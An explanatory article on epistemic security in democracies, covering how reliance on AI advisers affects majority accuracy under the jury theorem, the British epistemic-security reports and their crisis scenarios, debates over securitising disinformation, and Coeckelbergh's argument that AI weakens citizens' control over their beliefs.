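# Epistemic security and AI threats to shared knowledge in democracies

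## From one person's judgement to a society's shared knowledge

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. ("Epistemic" means "relating to knowledge".) Scientists, reporters, courts, teachers and online platforms all take part in these processes, as does anyone who shares a news story with a friend. AI systems now take part too, by writing text, selecting what people read, and answering questions that people once took to a newspaper, a library or a colleague. Democracies have a particular stake in these processes because they leave decisions to citizens, who must rely on others for most of what they know about public affairs.

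Much of the concern about AI is about its effect on individuals. For example, a citizen who asks a chatbot about every political question may stop judging such questions at all. Another concern is the effect on the public when millions of citizens ask the same chatbot. The two concerns need separate treatment because a change that makes each citizen better informed can make the public as a whole wrong more often.

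### Thinking for oneself and trusting others

Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to reach beliefs through their own reasoning, including a reasoned choice of whom to trust. The ideal goes back to the Enlightenment and is still popular. In their introduction to a collection on the subject, Matheson and Lougheed recall an open letter in which nearly 30 scholars from Princeton, Harvard and Yale urged new students to think for themselves.

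Nobody could follow that advice literally. No citizen can personally check the safety of a vaccine, the accuracy of a census and the assumptions behind a budget forecast. Dellsén points out in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* that, for almost any public fact, someone else is at least as reliable as oneself. A person who cared only about holding true beliefs would therefore often do better to defer.

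People can defer to experts without giving up autonomy. A patient who accepts a diagnosis because the doctor is qualified, has examined them and has no reason to mislead them has reasoned about whom to trust, unlike a patient who would believe anyone in a white coat, even if both end up with the same belief. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* ties the virtue to an "appropriate reliance" on one's own thinking, which is compatible with relying a great deal on other people's. Deciding whom to trust is harder when experts appear to disagree. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's project page *Epistemic Autonomy* gives the example of pandemic lockdowns, when health authorities cited experts, dissenters could do the same, and citizens had to choose between them without being experts themselves.

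Epistemic agency is the control a person has over forming and revising their beliefs. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) bases an argument about AI and democracy on this concept. Epistemic agency overlaps with autonomy but puts more weight on revision. Someone who reads only one newspaper may reason carefully about what it says and still have little chance to correct a mistaken belief, because nothing they read contradicts that belief.

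### What democracies ask citizens to know

How much this matters depends on what democracy requires of citizens. In thin conceptions of democracy, they only have to vote. The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a method of choosing leaders, in which citizens select the elite that will govern. Voters in such a system need little more than the ability to tell the candidates apart and some idea of how the current government has performed.

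Thick conceptions also ask citizens to deliberate and take part directly. Jürgen Habermas, for instance, requires open, rational and informed public debate, for which citizens need reliable information, access to other people's reasons, and a willingness to change their minds. Hélène Landemore, whose "epistemic" theory of democracy also leans towards the thick end, argues that large groups can make more intelligent decisions than small ones. On this view, the case for democracy rests partly on the quality of what citizens know.

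An AI system could serve one conception of democracy and damage the other. A chatbot that accurately summarised every party's programme would help Schumpeter's voter, but Habermas would have reason to object if people used it instead of arguing with one another. Coeckelbergh holds that even thin democracy fails when citizens lack epistemic agency, because a vote is supposed to express a choice the voter has actually made.

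### Why careful citizens are not enough

In *Citizen Knowledge*, the political philosopher Lisa Herzog (2023) proposes shifting attention from what "atomistic" individuals know to the division of labour through which a society creates, transmits and applies knowledge. She thinks the surveys that critics of democracy often cite, in which many voters cannot state basic facts about their own political system, focus on the wrong thing. She calls the structure that supports this division of labour epistemic infrastructure, meaning the institutions and systems a society uses to find, check and pass on knowledge, such as science, journalism, courts and online platforms. She gives special attention to schools, the media, and civil society organisations and unions.

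In a short essay on the same theme, Herzog notes that citizens who lack political knowledge can use rules of thumb or rely on intermediary organisations. For example, a nurse who has not read a health bill may belong to a union whose staff have read it. This works well if the staff read the bill honestly and somebody, perhaps a reporter, would notice if they did not. The nurse's competence as a voter thus depends partly on other people's work.

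The tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking shows how little individual care can do when this structure fails. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, Herzog (2022) recounts in the manuscript of *Citizen Knowledge* how companies delayed regulation for decades by funding the few scientists who doubted the link with lung cancer and exploiting journalists' habit of reporting both sides. A diligent reader who compared the two sides in a newspaper would have reasonably but wrongly concluded that the science was unsettled.

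Herzog concludes that epistemic infrastructures are public goods, which democracies must provide even if private suppliers deliver some of them. She also rejects the idea that an unregulated "marketplace of ideas" will produce truth, because companies have an interest in hiding knowledge that brings them responsibilities. Readers who think she blames market thinking too much (she presents it as one factor among several) can still accept her point that democracies depend on institutions as well as on careful individuals.

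### When better-informed voters make a worse majority

There is also a mathematical reason why protecting each person's accuracy does not protect the group's. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it, the theorem concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. It assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters are independent, meaning that one being right makes it no more likely that another is. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties), because it outvotes the scattered errors of individuals. Its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

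As an idealised example, suppose that 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives the chance that the majority is right, which is about 98%, compared with 60% for a single voter.

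Suppose the 101 voters all copy an AI adviser that is right 80% of the time. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but because their votes all repeat the same judgement, the majority is also right only 80% of the time.

This can happen even if only some voters copy the adviser. Suppose 41 voters follow the adviser and 60 stay independent. When the adviser is wrong, those 41 votes are wrong too, so the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 60 voters are right. On average only 36 of them are, and the chance of reaching 51 is below one in ten thousand. The majority is therefore right about 80% of the time, the same as if everyone had copied.

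| How the 101 voters decide | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 60% | 98% |
| 10 copy one adviser | 62% | 96% |
| 20 copy one adviser | 64% | 87% |
| 41 copy one adviser | 68% | 80% |
| All copy one adviser | 80% | 80% |
| All copy, split evenly among three independent advisers | 80% | 90% |
| All copy, split evenly among nine independent advisers | 80% | 98% |

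Theorists have long studied a version of this problem in which voters copy an "opinion leader" with some probability. According to *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), a large electorate can still overcome the leader's mistakes only if the probability of copying stays below *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is a voter's chance of choosing the right answer minus the chance of choosing the wrong one. Here *d* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the limit is one sixth. When the adviser is wrong, correct votes can come only from the independent voters, 60% of whom are right, and 60% of five sixths is exactly half of all votes. Above that limit, adding voters does not help if the same share copy.

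Karge also expresses copying as a correlation, the usual statistical measure of how far two votes move together. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability. At the limit of one sixth, the correlation is only about 0.03. Copying can therefore decide the outcome for the whole group even when it would be hard to notice by comparing pairs of voters.

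#### How much depends on the assumptions

Many political questions have no plainly correct answer. Whether a parliament should spend more on health care, for example, depends on values as well as facts, and some critics of jury theorems deny that such questions have a correct answer at all. The assumption that voters are equally competent is also unrealistic. When voters differ in ability, adding weaker ones can make the majority less reliable.

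Voters were not fully independent before AI either, because they have always shared newspapers, teachers and rumours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that votes based on the same evidence are not statistically independent, even when the ballot is secret. The starting figure of 98% is therefore too high for a real electorate, and the fall to 80% is too steep. The effect also depends on what the AI replaces. If those 41 voters had previously copied a newspaper that was right 70% of the time, switching to the AI would raise the majority's accuracy from about 70% to about 80%. An adviser that was right 99% of the time would be more accurate than even the independent majority, which is right 98% of the time.

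The most damaging assumption in the example is full copying. Estlund (1994) argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders does not easily rule independence either in or out. Independence depends on how people use the leaders' advice.

Suppose that all 101 voters consult the adviser, always accept its correct answers, and each independently catch 30% of its mistakes. Each voter is then right 86% of the time, but the majority is still right only 80% of the time, because about 70 voters accept any given mistake. If each voter catches 60% of the mistakes, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. Catching even a few mistakes makes a voter more accurate, but it changes the majority's decision only when most voters catch the same mistake.

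Consulting different advisers also helps, as the table shows, but only to the extent that they err separately, and different AI models often err together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how far errors coincide across families of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The measured correlations imply that if each model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among even an unlimited number of them would keep between 21% and 90% of a single model's error, making it right roughly 82% to 96% of the time.

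Agreement among such advisers can also give false comfort. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, and found that when their errors were strongly correlated, all 14 were wrong together on about 1.5% of questions. With independent errors, this would have happened on about one question in 20 million. A user who saw all 14 agree could not tell these cases from those in which all 14 were right.

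The jury theorem describes a single vote, but reliance on AI may also change what a society knows over time. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model of this effect. A physician who works through a difficult diagnosis learns something about the patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. An accurate AI recommendation serves the patient but removes the physician's reason to make that effort. Shared knowledge then declines, and because the AI draws on it, the AI's advice eventually gets worse. This collapse occurs only if people sharply cut their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) makes a related philosophical argument that reliable answers weaken people's incentive to understand why the answers are right.

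### What a society needs beyond accurate individuals

A society needs, among other things, sources that vary in their evidence and methods, so that a mistake in one does not recur in all the others. Visible disagreement is a poor measure of this variety, as a thought experiment from Dellsén shows. Half the members of a community copy one authority, and the other half copy a second who disagrees with the first. The community is as divided as it could be, yet only two people in it have done any thinking. A public split between two chatbots would be in the same position.

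Citizens who cannot check most claims also need warranted trust, meaning trust that depends on how reliable the source is. Dellsén gives the example of the 97% agreement among climate scientists that human activity contributes to global warming. If a few powerful scientists had proposed the idea and the others had taken their word for it, the agreement of thousands would be no stronger evidence than the agreement of those few. It is stronger evidence because climate scientists have largely evaluated the claim for themselves. For the same reason, Herzog wants journalists to check whether experts who agree have reached their conclusions independently.

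Trust also depends on whether experts listen. After the Chernobyl disaster, scientists advising sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, relied on theoretical risk models and at first disregarded what the farmers knew about their own hills. Herzog points out that the two sides eventually worked together, helped by local farming union officials and the scientists' regular visits to the farms.

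Finally, people need enough common ground to argue and act together. Herzog defends the modest ideal of agreement on basic facts, because without it each political side has its own truths and its own methods for establishing them, and democratic deliberation becomes impossible. People can still disagree about values, and even about what the facts imply. For example, two parties can argue about whether to cut a budget deficit only if both accept roughly the same figure for it.

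Common ground can conflict with variety in what people believe. If everyone consulted the same AI adviser, they would share many beliefs, including the adviser's mistakes. Advisers tailored to each person's existing views might lead people to make different mistakes, but people might then also argue from different facts. Shared standards of evidence can ease this conflict, because two laboratories or newspapers that work separately can still accept the same test of who was right.

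## Epistemic security: the 2020 report and its successors

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Seger, Avin, Pearson and colleagues (2020) asked in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* what a democracy needs to act together in a crisis. Three British organisations worked on the report: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival; the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research agency of the Ministry of Defence. CSER explains in its summary that people are less likely to act together if they do not agree on what the crisis is or whether the proposed response would work.

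### Four processes that can fail

Seger and colleagues' definition of epistemic security covers the production, distribution, acquisition and assessment of reliable information. Any of these processes can fail while the others work.

Production is the work of finding things out. It fails, for example, when a researcher announces a treatment before anyone has tested it properly. CSER lists unverified treatment discoveries among the problems of the pandemic.

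Distribution is how findings reach other people. A doctor may know about an outbreak, but the public will not hear of it if an employer or government silences the doctor. CSER thinks silencing important sources was one reason people lost trust in health authorities.

Acquisition is the step in which people take in information. A council may send a flood warning to every phone in a town, and some residents will still miss it among forty other notifications. One published abstract of the report leaves acquisition out of the definition, but distinguishing it from distribution is useful because sending the warning to more phones would not help those residents.

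Assessment means judging whether to believe the information one has received. Seger, in *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), illustrates a failure of assessment with a 2017 panic at Oxford Circus in London. Two men shouted at each other on an underground platform, false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter, and Christmas shoppers stampeded. Assessment can also fail by leaving people unable to decide what to believe. Seger imagines someone who receives an emergency text about a nuclear strike, suspects it could be fake, and cannot find out.

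### Workshops and systems maps

The 2020 report grew out of workshops with professionals interested in misinformation, information technology and crisis response. They and the organisers developed six scenarios: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction.

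For each scenario, the participants drew a map of who could affect whom. In the map of the health crisis, hostile actors are red, groups working to contain the crisis are blue, and the public and other affected groups are green. Yellow marks the points where somebody could intervene. For example, a map might link a seller of fake cures (red) to worried patients (green) and to a health agency (blue) trying to reach the same patients. An intervention could block the seller's advertisements or help the agency reply faster. The report also recommends red-teaming, in which participants plan an attack from the adversary's point of view to find weak spots.

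One of the four themes that recurred across the scenarios was that modern technology makes it easier for "adversaries and blunderers" to interfere with decisions. Adversaries mean to do harm, while blunderers do it by accident, for example by forwarding a false cure to relatives. An epistemic threat is therefore anything that interferes with the four processes, intentionally or not. Adversaries have gained better tools since 2020. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Alexander Martin, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that state-linked actors in Iran and China and a private Israeli firm have begun running influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI systems.

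The workshops also covered how publishers compete for attention, sometimes sacrificing accuracy to win it, because people can read only a small part of what is available. Another theme was insular communities, which reject information that challenges their views and whose strong group identity deepens polarisation.

The remaining theme was that technology makes individual sources harder to judge. Seger points out that people often rely on shortcuts, such as checking whether many others believe a claim, and that automated accounts can exploit this by making a fringe view look popular. Fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Seger's examples are claims that videos were faked, which helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

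### Seven recommendations and no list of fixes

The seven recommendations of Seger and colleagues serve four purposes:

- **Making falsehood more costly.** CSER's examples are penalties for knowingly spreading false information and fines for information organisations that skip minimum fact-checking.
- **Helping people find reliable information.** An independent body might certify sources that do all they practicably can to spread well-founded information. Governments and others could also "signal boost" reliable information, borrowing methods such as scientific replication and legal standards of evidence.
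- **Spotting threats early.** This covers monitoring for hostile activity during crises, as well as systems mapping and red-teaming.
- **Building expertise.** Governments should know which experts to call before a crisis starts, and should fund research groups that train more of them.

The authors warn against treating these problems separately, because a solution to one can make another worse. Fines for skipping fact-checks might hurt small local newspapers most, and if some of them closed, residents would have fewer ways to check a rumour. A campaign that warned people about deepfakes might lead them to doubt genuine recordings. A map of how the problems are connected can help a government notice such side effects before it acts. It is less helpful for deciding what to do first, because it does not show how strong each connection is.

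### The rising threshold

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that epistemic security deserves priority among global catastrophic risks (GCRs). In Seger's account, a society needs a certain level of epistemic security to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces. If that threshold rises faster than the society improves, the society can become more secure and still fall short. Seger therefore does not assume that societies are in a particularly bad state now, or that threats to knowledge will get much worse.

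Suppose a government needs a day to get a trusted correction to most citizens, and worried customers need three days to empty a bank because they have to queue at its branches. Ten years later, the government needs only six hours, but customers with banking apps can empty the bank in three hours. The government now corrects rumours four times as fast, but it can no longer stop the run in time.

This argument answers the objection that people have better access to information than ever. Seger accepts this, and even that the world is more epistemically secure than ever in this respect. *Are we ready?*, published by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in November 2026, gives some support to the idea that crises are becoming more demanding. It found that British resilience plans mostly address one emergency at a time, although several could happen at once or trigger one another.

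Testing the argument would require measuring both the actual and required levels in the same units over several years. For the actual level, researchers could record how long accurate information takes to reach people, how many believe it, and how many act on it. For the required level, they would have to specify in advance what a given crisis demands, such as the share of residents who must leave a flood zone within twelve hours. Otherwise, any failed response could count as proof that the society was below its threshold, making the argument circular. Researchers would also need to separate failures of information from other failures. For example, residents may believe a flood warning but stay because they have no car.

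Even the effects of hostile campaigns are hard to measure. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* uses "estimating" rather than "measuring" because the available data and methods are imprecise. It separates effort, exposure and effect. A campaign might publish 10,000 posts (effort) that two million people see (exposure) without changing what anyone does (effect). Counting posts or views would therefore be little help in judging whether a society is above its threshold. The argument describes a way societies could fail, but nobody has yet shown that the gap is growing.

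### The 2026 report and its bank run

Several later projects have applied the idea to policy. *Epistemic Security 2029* (2025), by the British think tank Demos, recommended that the UK government clarify who is responsible for epistemic security, update regulation, support domestic media and protect elections and candidates. *Verification, Deliberation, Accountability* (2025), by the academic Natalie Martin and Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, proposed that democracy works only when people can see and trust those three processes. It also offered a way to diagnose when democracy is "hollowing" out.

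The closest successor to the 2020 report is *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, which Seger and five co-authors published in January 2026. Demos produced it with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. In September 2025, 30 experts from industry, academia and government met to develop four scenarios (Seger 2026, *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*). In one, deepfakes falsely blame a minority community for a far-right chemical attack. In another, the legal system breaks down because digital records are corrupted and evidence cannot be verified. In a third, a foreign technology superpower uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

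The fourth is a financial crash, which unfolds as follows:

1. Hostile states spend a long time weakening confidence in British banks, using trolls, targeted disinformation and exaggerated stories with some basis in fact.
2. Small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light. Propagandists present them as evidence of a cover-up, and people stop trusting official reassurances.
3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
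4. So many customers withdraw or transfer money that digital banking systems fail.
5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, which people take as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

A false rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that makes it fail. Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. A customer who knows that the rumour is false may still withdraw their savings, because they expect other customers to believe it. To stop the run, customers need common knowledge that the bank is safe, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A chatbot that privately told every customer that the bank was safe might therefore calm people less than a broadcast that everyone knew the others had watched. Deposit insurance reduces the problem, since customers with insured savings have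 less reason to rush to withdraw them.

Seger's main precedent is Metro Bank, where customers withdrew money in 2019 after WhatsApp rumours that the bank was in trouble, although it was solvent. A fall in its share price had made the rumours plausible. This supports the idea that a partly true rumour can start a run, but it does not show that the run would spread to other banks, which the later steps of the scenario depend on.

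The Southport riots of 2024 are a closer match for the chemical-attack scenario. After a knife attack killed three girls in the English town, official information came slowly. False stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime, and rioters targeted Muslim and migrant communities. Seger blames the delay for leaving a "news vacuum". That vacuum could have formed without AI, and a deepfake detector would not have filled it. Demos' later report *Fill the Void* (2026) similarly links clashes over asylum housing to failing local information.

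Seger supports other steps of the crash scenario with separate facts. For example, only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy, and one person lost £76,000 in a scam that used deepfakes of a trusted figure such as the consumer champion Martin Lewis. But a sequence of plausible steps can still be unlikely. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the full sequence would have about a 3% chance. At 80% per step, it would have about a 33% chance. Seger writes that if the scenario has not happened yet, this is because the right combination of factors has not aligned, which may be true but could be said of almost any disaster that has not happened.

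### Whether the earlier workshops were predictive

Seger also claims that similar exercises by the authors have been "predictive", and that they anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics resembling the Southport riots. The first report came out in October 2020, well into the pandemic, so its publication date does not support the claim about COVID-19. However, *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations, reports that the 2026 document dates the earlier scenario work to 2018. One scenario from that year reportedly involved a global pandemic, speculation about its origin and widespread disinformation. If the date is right, that scenario came before COVID-19.

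Publishing a scenario before a similar event occurs does not by itself show skill at prediction. Governments had planned for pandemics for years, and rumours had accompanied earlier outbreaks, so a pandemic with misinformation was a sensible but unsurprising scenario. Seger's article also lists two successes but not the outcomes of the other scenarios. The closest of the 2020 report's six scenarios to the Southport riots is xenophobic ethnic cleansing, which is far more extreme, and counting such a partial resemblance as a success makes it hard to identify a failed prediction.

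A fair test would require the organisers to publish their scenarios in advance, with dates, probabilities and criteria for deciding whether each had come true. They could then compare the scenarios' accuracy with that of guesses by people who had not attended the workshops. The US cybersecurity agency CISA claims less for its own scenario, *Deep Disinformation* (2023), which it calls hypothetical and speculative and offers as a starting point for discussion. Workshops can be useful in that role without predicting anything, because discussing a scenario can reveal weaknesses even if it never happens.

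### Who decides what is reliable?

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat, which can justify exceptional measures. Critics worry that a government that sees knowledge as a security matter will come to see its opponents' arguments as attacks. Hobson and Corry (2023) criticise security thinking in existential-risk studies, the field in which the 2020 report originated, though they cite Seger only in passing. Seger also discussed possible harms of securitising knowledge on the podcast Futurized in 2024. The same worry applies to the maps, because mapmakers who assume that the government belongs among the blue responders may overlook cases in which the government itself spreads the falsehood.

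In September 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. Martin reports that its powers are still unclear, including what "disrupt" would mean. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told Martin that a centre inside the Cabinet Office would differ greatly from an agency accountable to Parliament. In the same speech, Burnham attacked people who promote a "negative, corrosive narrative" about the country. This is the kind of language that critics fear, since a negative narrative can be accurate.

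Hurfurt (2026) bases the warning in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* on the record of earlier British units, which accused newspapers of spreading disinformation, and on military surveillance of members of Parliament. *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (Jankowicz, 2026) is more sympathetic to the new centre but compares its task with a failed attempt by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2022.

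France's agency Viginum has a narrower remit. It acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception. It does not investigate domestic actors or rule on whether individual claims are true. These limits reduce the risk of censorship, but they leave out blunderers and domestic politicians, who can do as much damage to public knowledge as a foreign government.

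Others defend the language of security. Mulgan (2026), in *Collective stupidity is a security threat*, calls for "cognitive rearmament", partly because states such as Russia and China already spend heavily on influencing foreign populations. But much of what Mulgan wants is education in critical thinking for children and adults, which a government could fund without calling it defence. Other writers compare disinformation with pollution and favour treating its root causes. In Southport, that would mean asking why residents had so little trustworthy information, as well as who posted the lies.

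The force of the objection depends on the measure, because different measures ask officials to judge different things:

| Measure | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| Penalties for false speech | Whether a statement is false and whether the speaker knew it |
| Certification of sources | Whether an outlet's checking methods are good enough |
| Support for local news | Which outlets qualify for money |
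| Provenance (digital signatures, watermarks) | Where a file came from and whether anyone altered it |
| Crisis planning | When an emergency has begun and what platforms must then do |

Penalties carry the greatest risk, because they make the state a judge of truth when the truth may be uncertain. In early 2020, health authorities in several countries advised the general public against wearing masks, then later recommended them. Legislators would have had to reverse, within months, any law against false claims about masks. Limiting penalties to knowing falsehoods, as CSER suggests, protects honest dissenters, but only if prosecutors have to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false. Some governments are going ahead with penalties, and Mulgan notes that Wales passed a law in 2026 banning lies in political communication. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy*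 (2026) reports that the charity Full Fact wants ministers to strengthen rules on political deepfakes. Enforcing such rules can require a simpler judgment about whether the person in the recording really said those words.

The seven areas for action in the 2026 report are local and regional news, media literacy, provenance, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis protocols for platforms, and government preparedness. None is a penalty for false speech, but they still involve choices that a government could abuse. It might fund only friendly newspapers, for instance, unless an independent body distributed the money under published rules. Provenance has a different limit, since a signature can show that a photograph is unaltered but not that its caption is true.

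Powerful organisations would still shape these decisions if nothing were done, because platforms already choose what billions of people see. Demos' follow-up, *Epistemic Security* (August 2026), therefore asks the next British government to confront "unaccountable corporate power" as well as dependence on foreign suppliers.

Researchers who interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident want the UK government to set severity thresholds for AI information threats and make formal arrangements for sharing data with AI companies (Think Digital Partners, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, 2026). If ministers published the thresholds in advance, Parliament and the courts could later check whether officials had kept to them.

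## Coeckelbergh's argument that AI weakens citizens' control over their beliefs

Work on epistemic security asks what a society needs in order to act on good information. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, asks what happens to the individual citizen. He argues that AI can damage democracy by making it harder for people to form and revise their own political beliefs, even when nobody lies to them. The paper came out in November 2022, about a week before ChatGPT, so its examples are mostly search engines, social media feeds and deepfakes. The argument runs as follows:

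1. Democracy needs citizens with political agency, whose votes and arguments express beliefs that are in some sense their own.
2. Political agency requires some control over how one forms and revises political beliefs (epistemic agency).
3. AI can reduce that control.
4. Therefore, AI can undermine political agency, and democracy with it.

The second premise is plausible in extreme cases. If a regime has brainwashed a citizen, her vote reflects only what the regime wants. But under this premise citizens need only *some* control, so a reduction harms democracy only if it leaves them with too little. Someone whose search results get slightly worse has lost a little control and can still cast a meaningful vote. Coeckelbergh does not say how much control is enough. He concludes only that AI makes epistemic agency harder to exercise, and that this is not inevitable.

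### Four ways to lose control

A person who has seen many convincing fakes may stop believing what other people show her. Coeckelbergh thinks she may then doubt her own ability to tell what is real. He calls this feeling "epistemic shame", after the philosopher Günther Anders's idea that people feel ashamed beside machines more perfect than themselves. She might see through a human liar, whose abilities are roughly the same as hers, but she has little chance against an AI system that makes and detects fakes better than any human.

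Coeckelbergh admits that this shame is partly misplaced, since there is always a person using the AI to deceive. Citizens can expose that person, but people who use AI this way usually understand it better than their targets do. The paper's evidence for this route is thin. Coeckelbergh concedes that deepfakes had not yet had much political impact. The paper's main example, a 2019 video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, was real footage slowed down, which did not require AI.

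Micro-targeting means choosing political messages to fit people's personal data. In the best-known case, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to help Donald Trump's 2016 campaign target voters by personality type, and software tested thousands of versions of an advertisement. Such messages can influence people without being false. In a talk at Oxford, Coeckelbergh (2023) objected that the people targeted don't know about the influence and haven't agreed to it. A label reading "you are seeing this because you seem anxious" would make the targeting less secret, but the message might still influence them.

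An epistemic bubble is a social setting in which other views are missing, whether or not anyone meant to exclude them. For example, someone might get all their political news from Facebook friends who agree with them. Coeckelbergh thinks this person loses agency in two ways, because an algorithm chooses what they read and they rarely meet an argument that could change their mind. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes bubbles from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. An opposing article might help someone in a bubble, but someone in an echo chamber would probably dismiss it.

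Researchers disagree about how common bubbles are. Coeckelbergh cites Dubois and Blank (2018), who argue that people interested in politics use many kinds of media, which weakens the effect of any one of them. Other researchers have found signs of depolarisation. He replies that "in so far as" bubbles exist, he has explained why they are bad for democracy. This is a fair defence of a conceptual argument, but such an argument cannot show how large the danger is.

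The last route concerns statistics. Coeckelbergh worries that AI makes correlations so easy to find that people stop looking for causes. He accepts that the correlations may be true. In one of his examples, a government bombards citizens with COVID-19 figures, and they do not ask what lies behind them. In the other, a search engine leads someone who looks up COVID-19 to conspiracy theories, because people who search for the topic also tend to believe such theories. That person may never see a statistic, so the lessons in statistics that Coeckelbergh recommends would do little about the correlation hidden in the search ranking, though they would help with the government's figures.

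In his 2023 Oxford talk, Coeckelbergh extended the worry to chatbots because they rely on statistics about which words occur together. He said twice that he was "not so sure" about this part of the argument. Text produced from word patterns can still explain causes. A chatbot can describe how tobacco smoke damages DNA, for instance, and researchers used statistics to establish that smoking causes cancer.

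### Claire's belief

To show how these influences work together, Coeckelbergh borrows the character Claire from *Epistemic Deontologism and Strong Doxastic Voluntarism* (Bondy, 2015). Claire grew up among white supremacists and believes that white people like her are superior. She then learns that no scientific evidence supports this. Can she give up the belief, or at least stop relying on it when deciding how to treat people?

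Coeckelbergh adds AI to the story. A political campaign targets Claire with racist advertisements. Her feed is full of people who share her old belief. When she looks for information, she finds a true statistic showing that white people in her society tend to be more successful, which seems to confirm the belief she grew up with.

In the Oxford talk, Coeckelbergh said that skin colour and success have no causal relationship. That is too strong, because skin colour does affect success in a society where employers discriminate. But this correction strengthens his case for causal explanations. Claire needs to learn about discrimination because it can explain the statistic without implying that anyone is superior.

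Nobody forces Claire to remain a racist, but Coeckelbergh (2025) writes in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that revising a belief takes more effort than keeping it. Revision is even harder when the belief is part of a person's identity, and Claire wants to become a different kind of person as well as correct an error. Coeckelbergh adds that if she already thinks racism is wrong, this moral belief could help her by giving her a reason to distrust the convenient statistic.

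Some self-doubt would also help Claire. The 2022 paper warns that fakes could make citizens doubt themselves, yet it also recommends teaching them to "experience epistemic doubt". These positions are consistent only if they involve different kinds of doubt. Claire should question a particular belief while trusting that she can find out whether it is true, a trust that a citizen with epistemic shame has lost.

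To show that AI has reduced Claire's control over her beliefs, Coeckelbergh would also need to compare her with a similar person who had no access to AI. Claire acquired her belief without any help from AI. If she had lived in a small town in 1950, her neighbours and the local newspaper might have formed an equally tight bubble, and she would have had no search engine to help her out of it. Coeckelbergh agrees that bubbles are old but thinks AI makes them faster to form, broader and more effective.

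Coeckelbergh compares Claire's situation with nudging, which means steering people's choices without removing any options. A supermarket that puts snacks beside the checkout nudges customers to buy them. Customers can still refuse, but the layout may influence them without their noticing. Similarly, a feed can make Claire less likely to change her mind while leaving her free to do so.

Coeckelbergh objects to such influence both because it makes beliefs harder to revise and because it is hidden. These objections can lead to opposite verdicts, so it is unclear what makes the influence objectionable. For example, a search engine that put the best evidence against racism at the top would also be nudging Claire. This ranking would be an improvement if the problem is that beliefs become harder to revise, but as bad as the racist feed if the problem is that the influence is hidden.

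### From self-doubt to rule by those who control the AI

The 2022 paper then argues that citizens' self-doubt could lead to technocracy (rule by experts) or even totalitarianism. If people cannot recognise fakes, they need machines to do it, or experts who operate the machines. They then depend on whoever controls the machines to tell them what is true. Those controllers can ask why people who cannot tell truth from falsehood should have political power. Coeckelbergh compares these rulers to Plato's philosopher-kings and calls them "data science kings".

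Relying on a tool does not by itself give its owner political power. Software that confirms a video of a minister is genuine, for example, does not settle whether the minister's policy is good. The danger is greater if one company or government owns the only trusted detector, because it could call an embarrassing recording fake and nobody could check. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns that centralised use of AI against misinformation risks overconfidence in fallible authorities, and recommends letting people contest claims in public debate.

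Coeckelbergh considers the objection that AI might spread power more widely. He replies that people once had similar hopes for the internet, and that large technology companies and authoritarian states have since used AI to strengthen their own positions.

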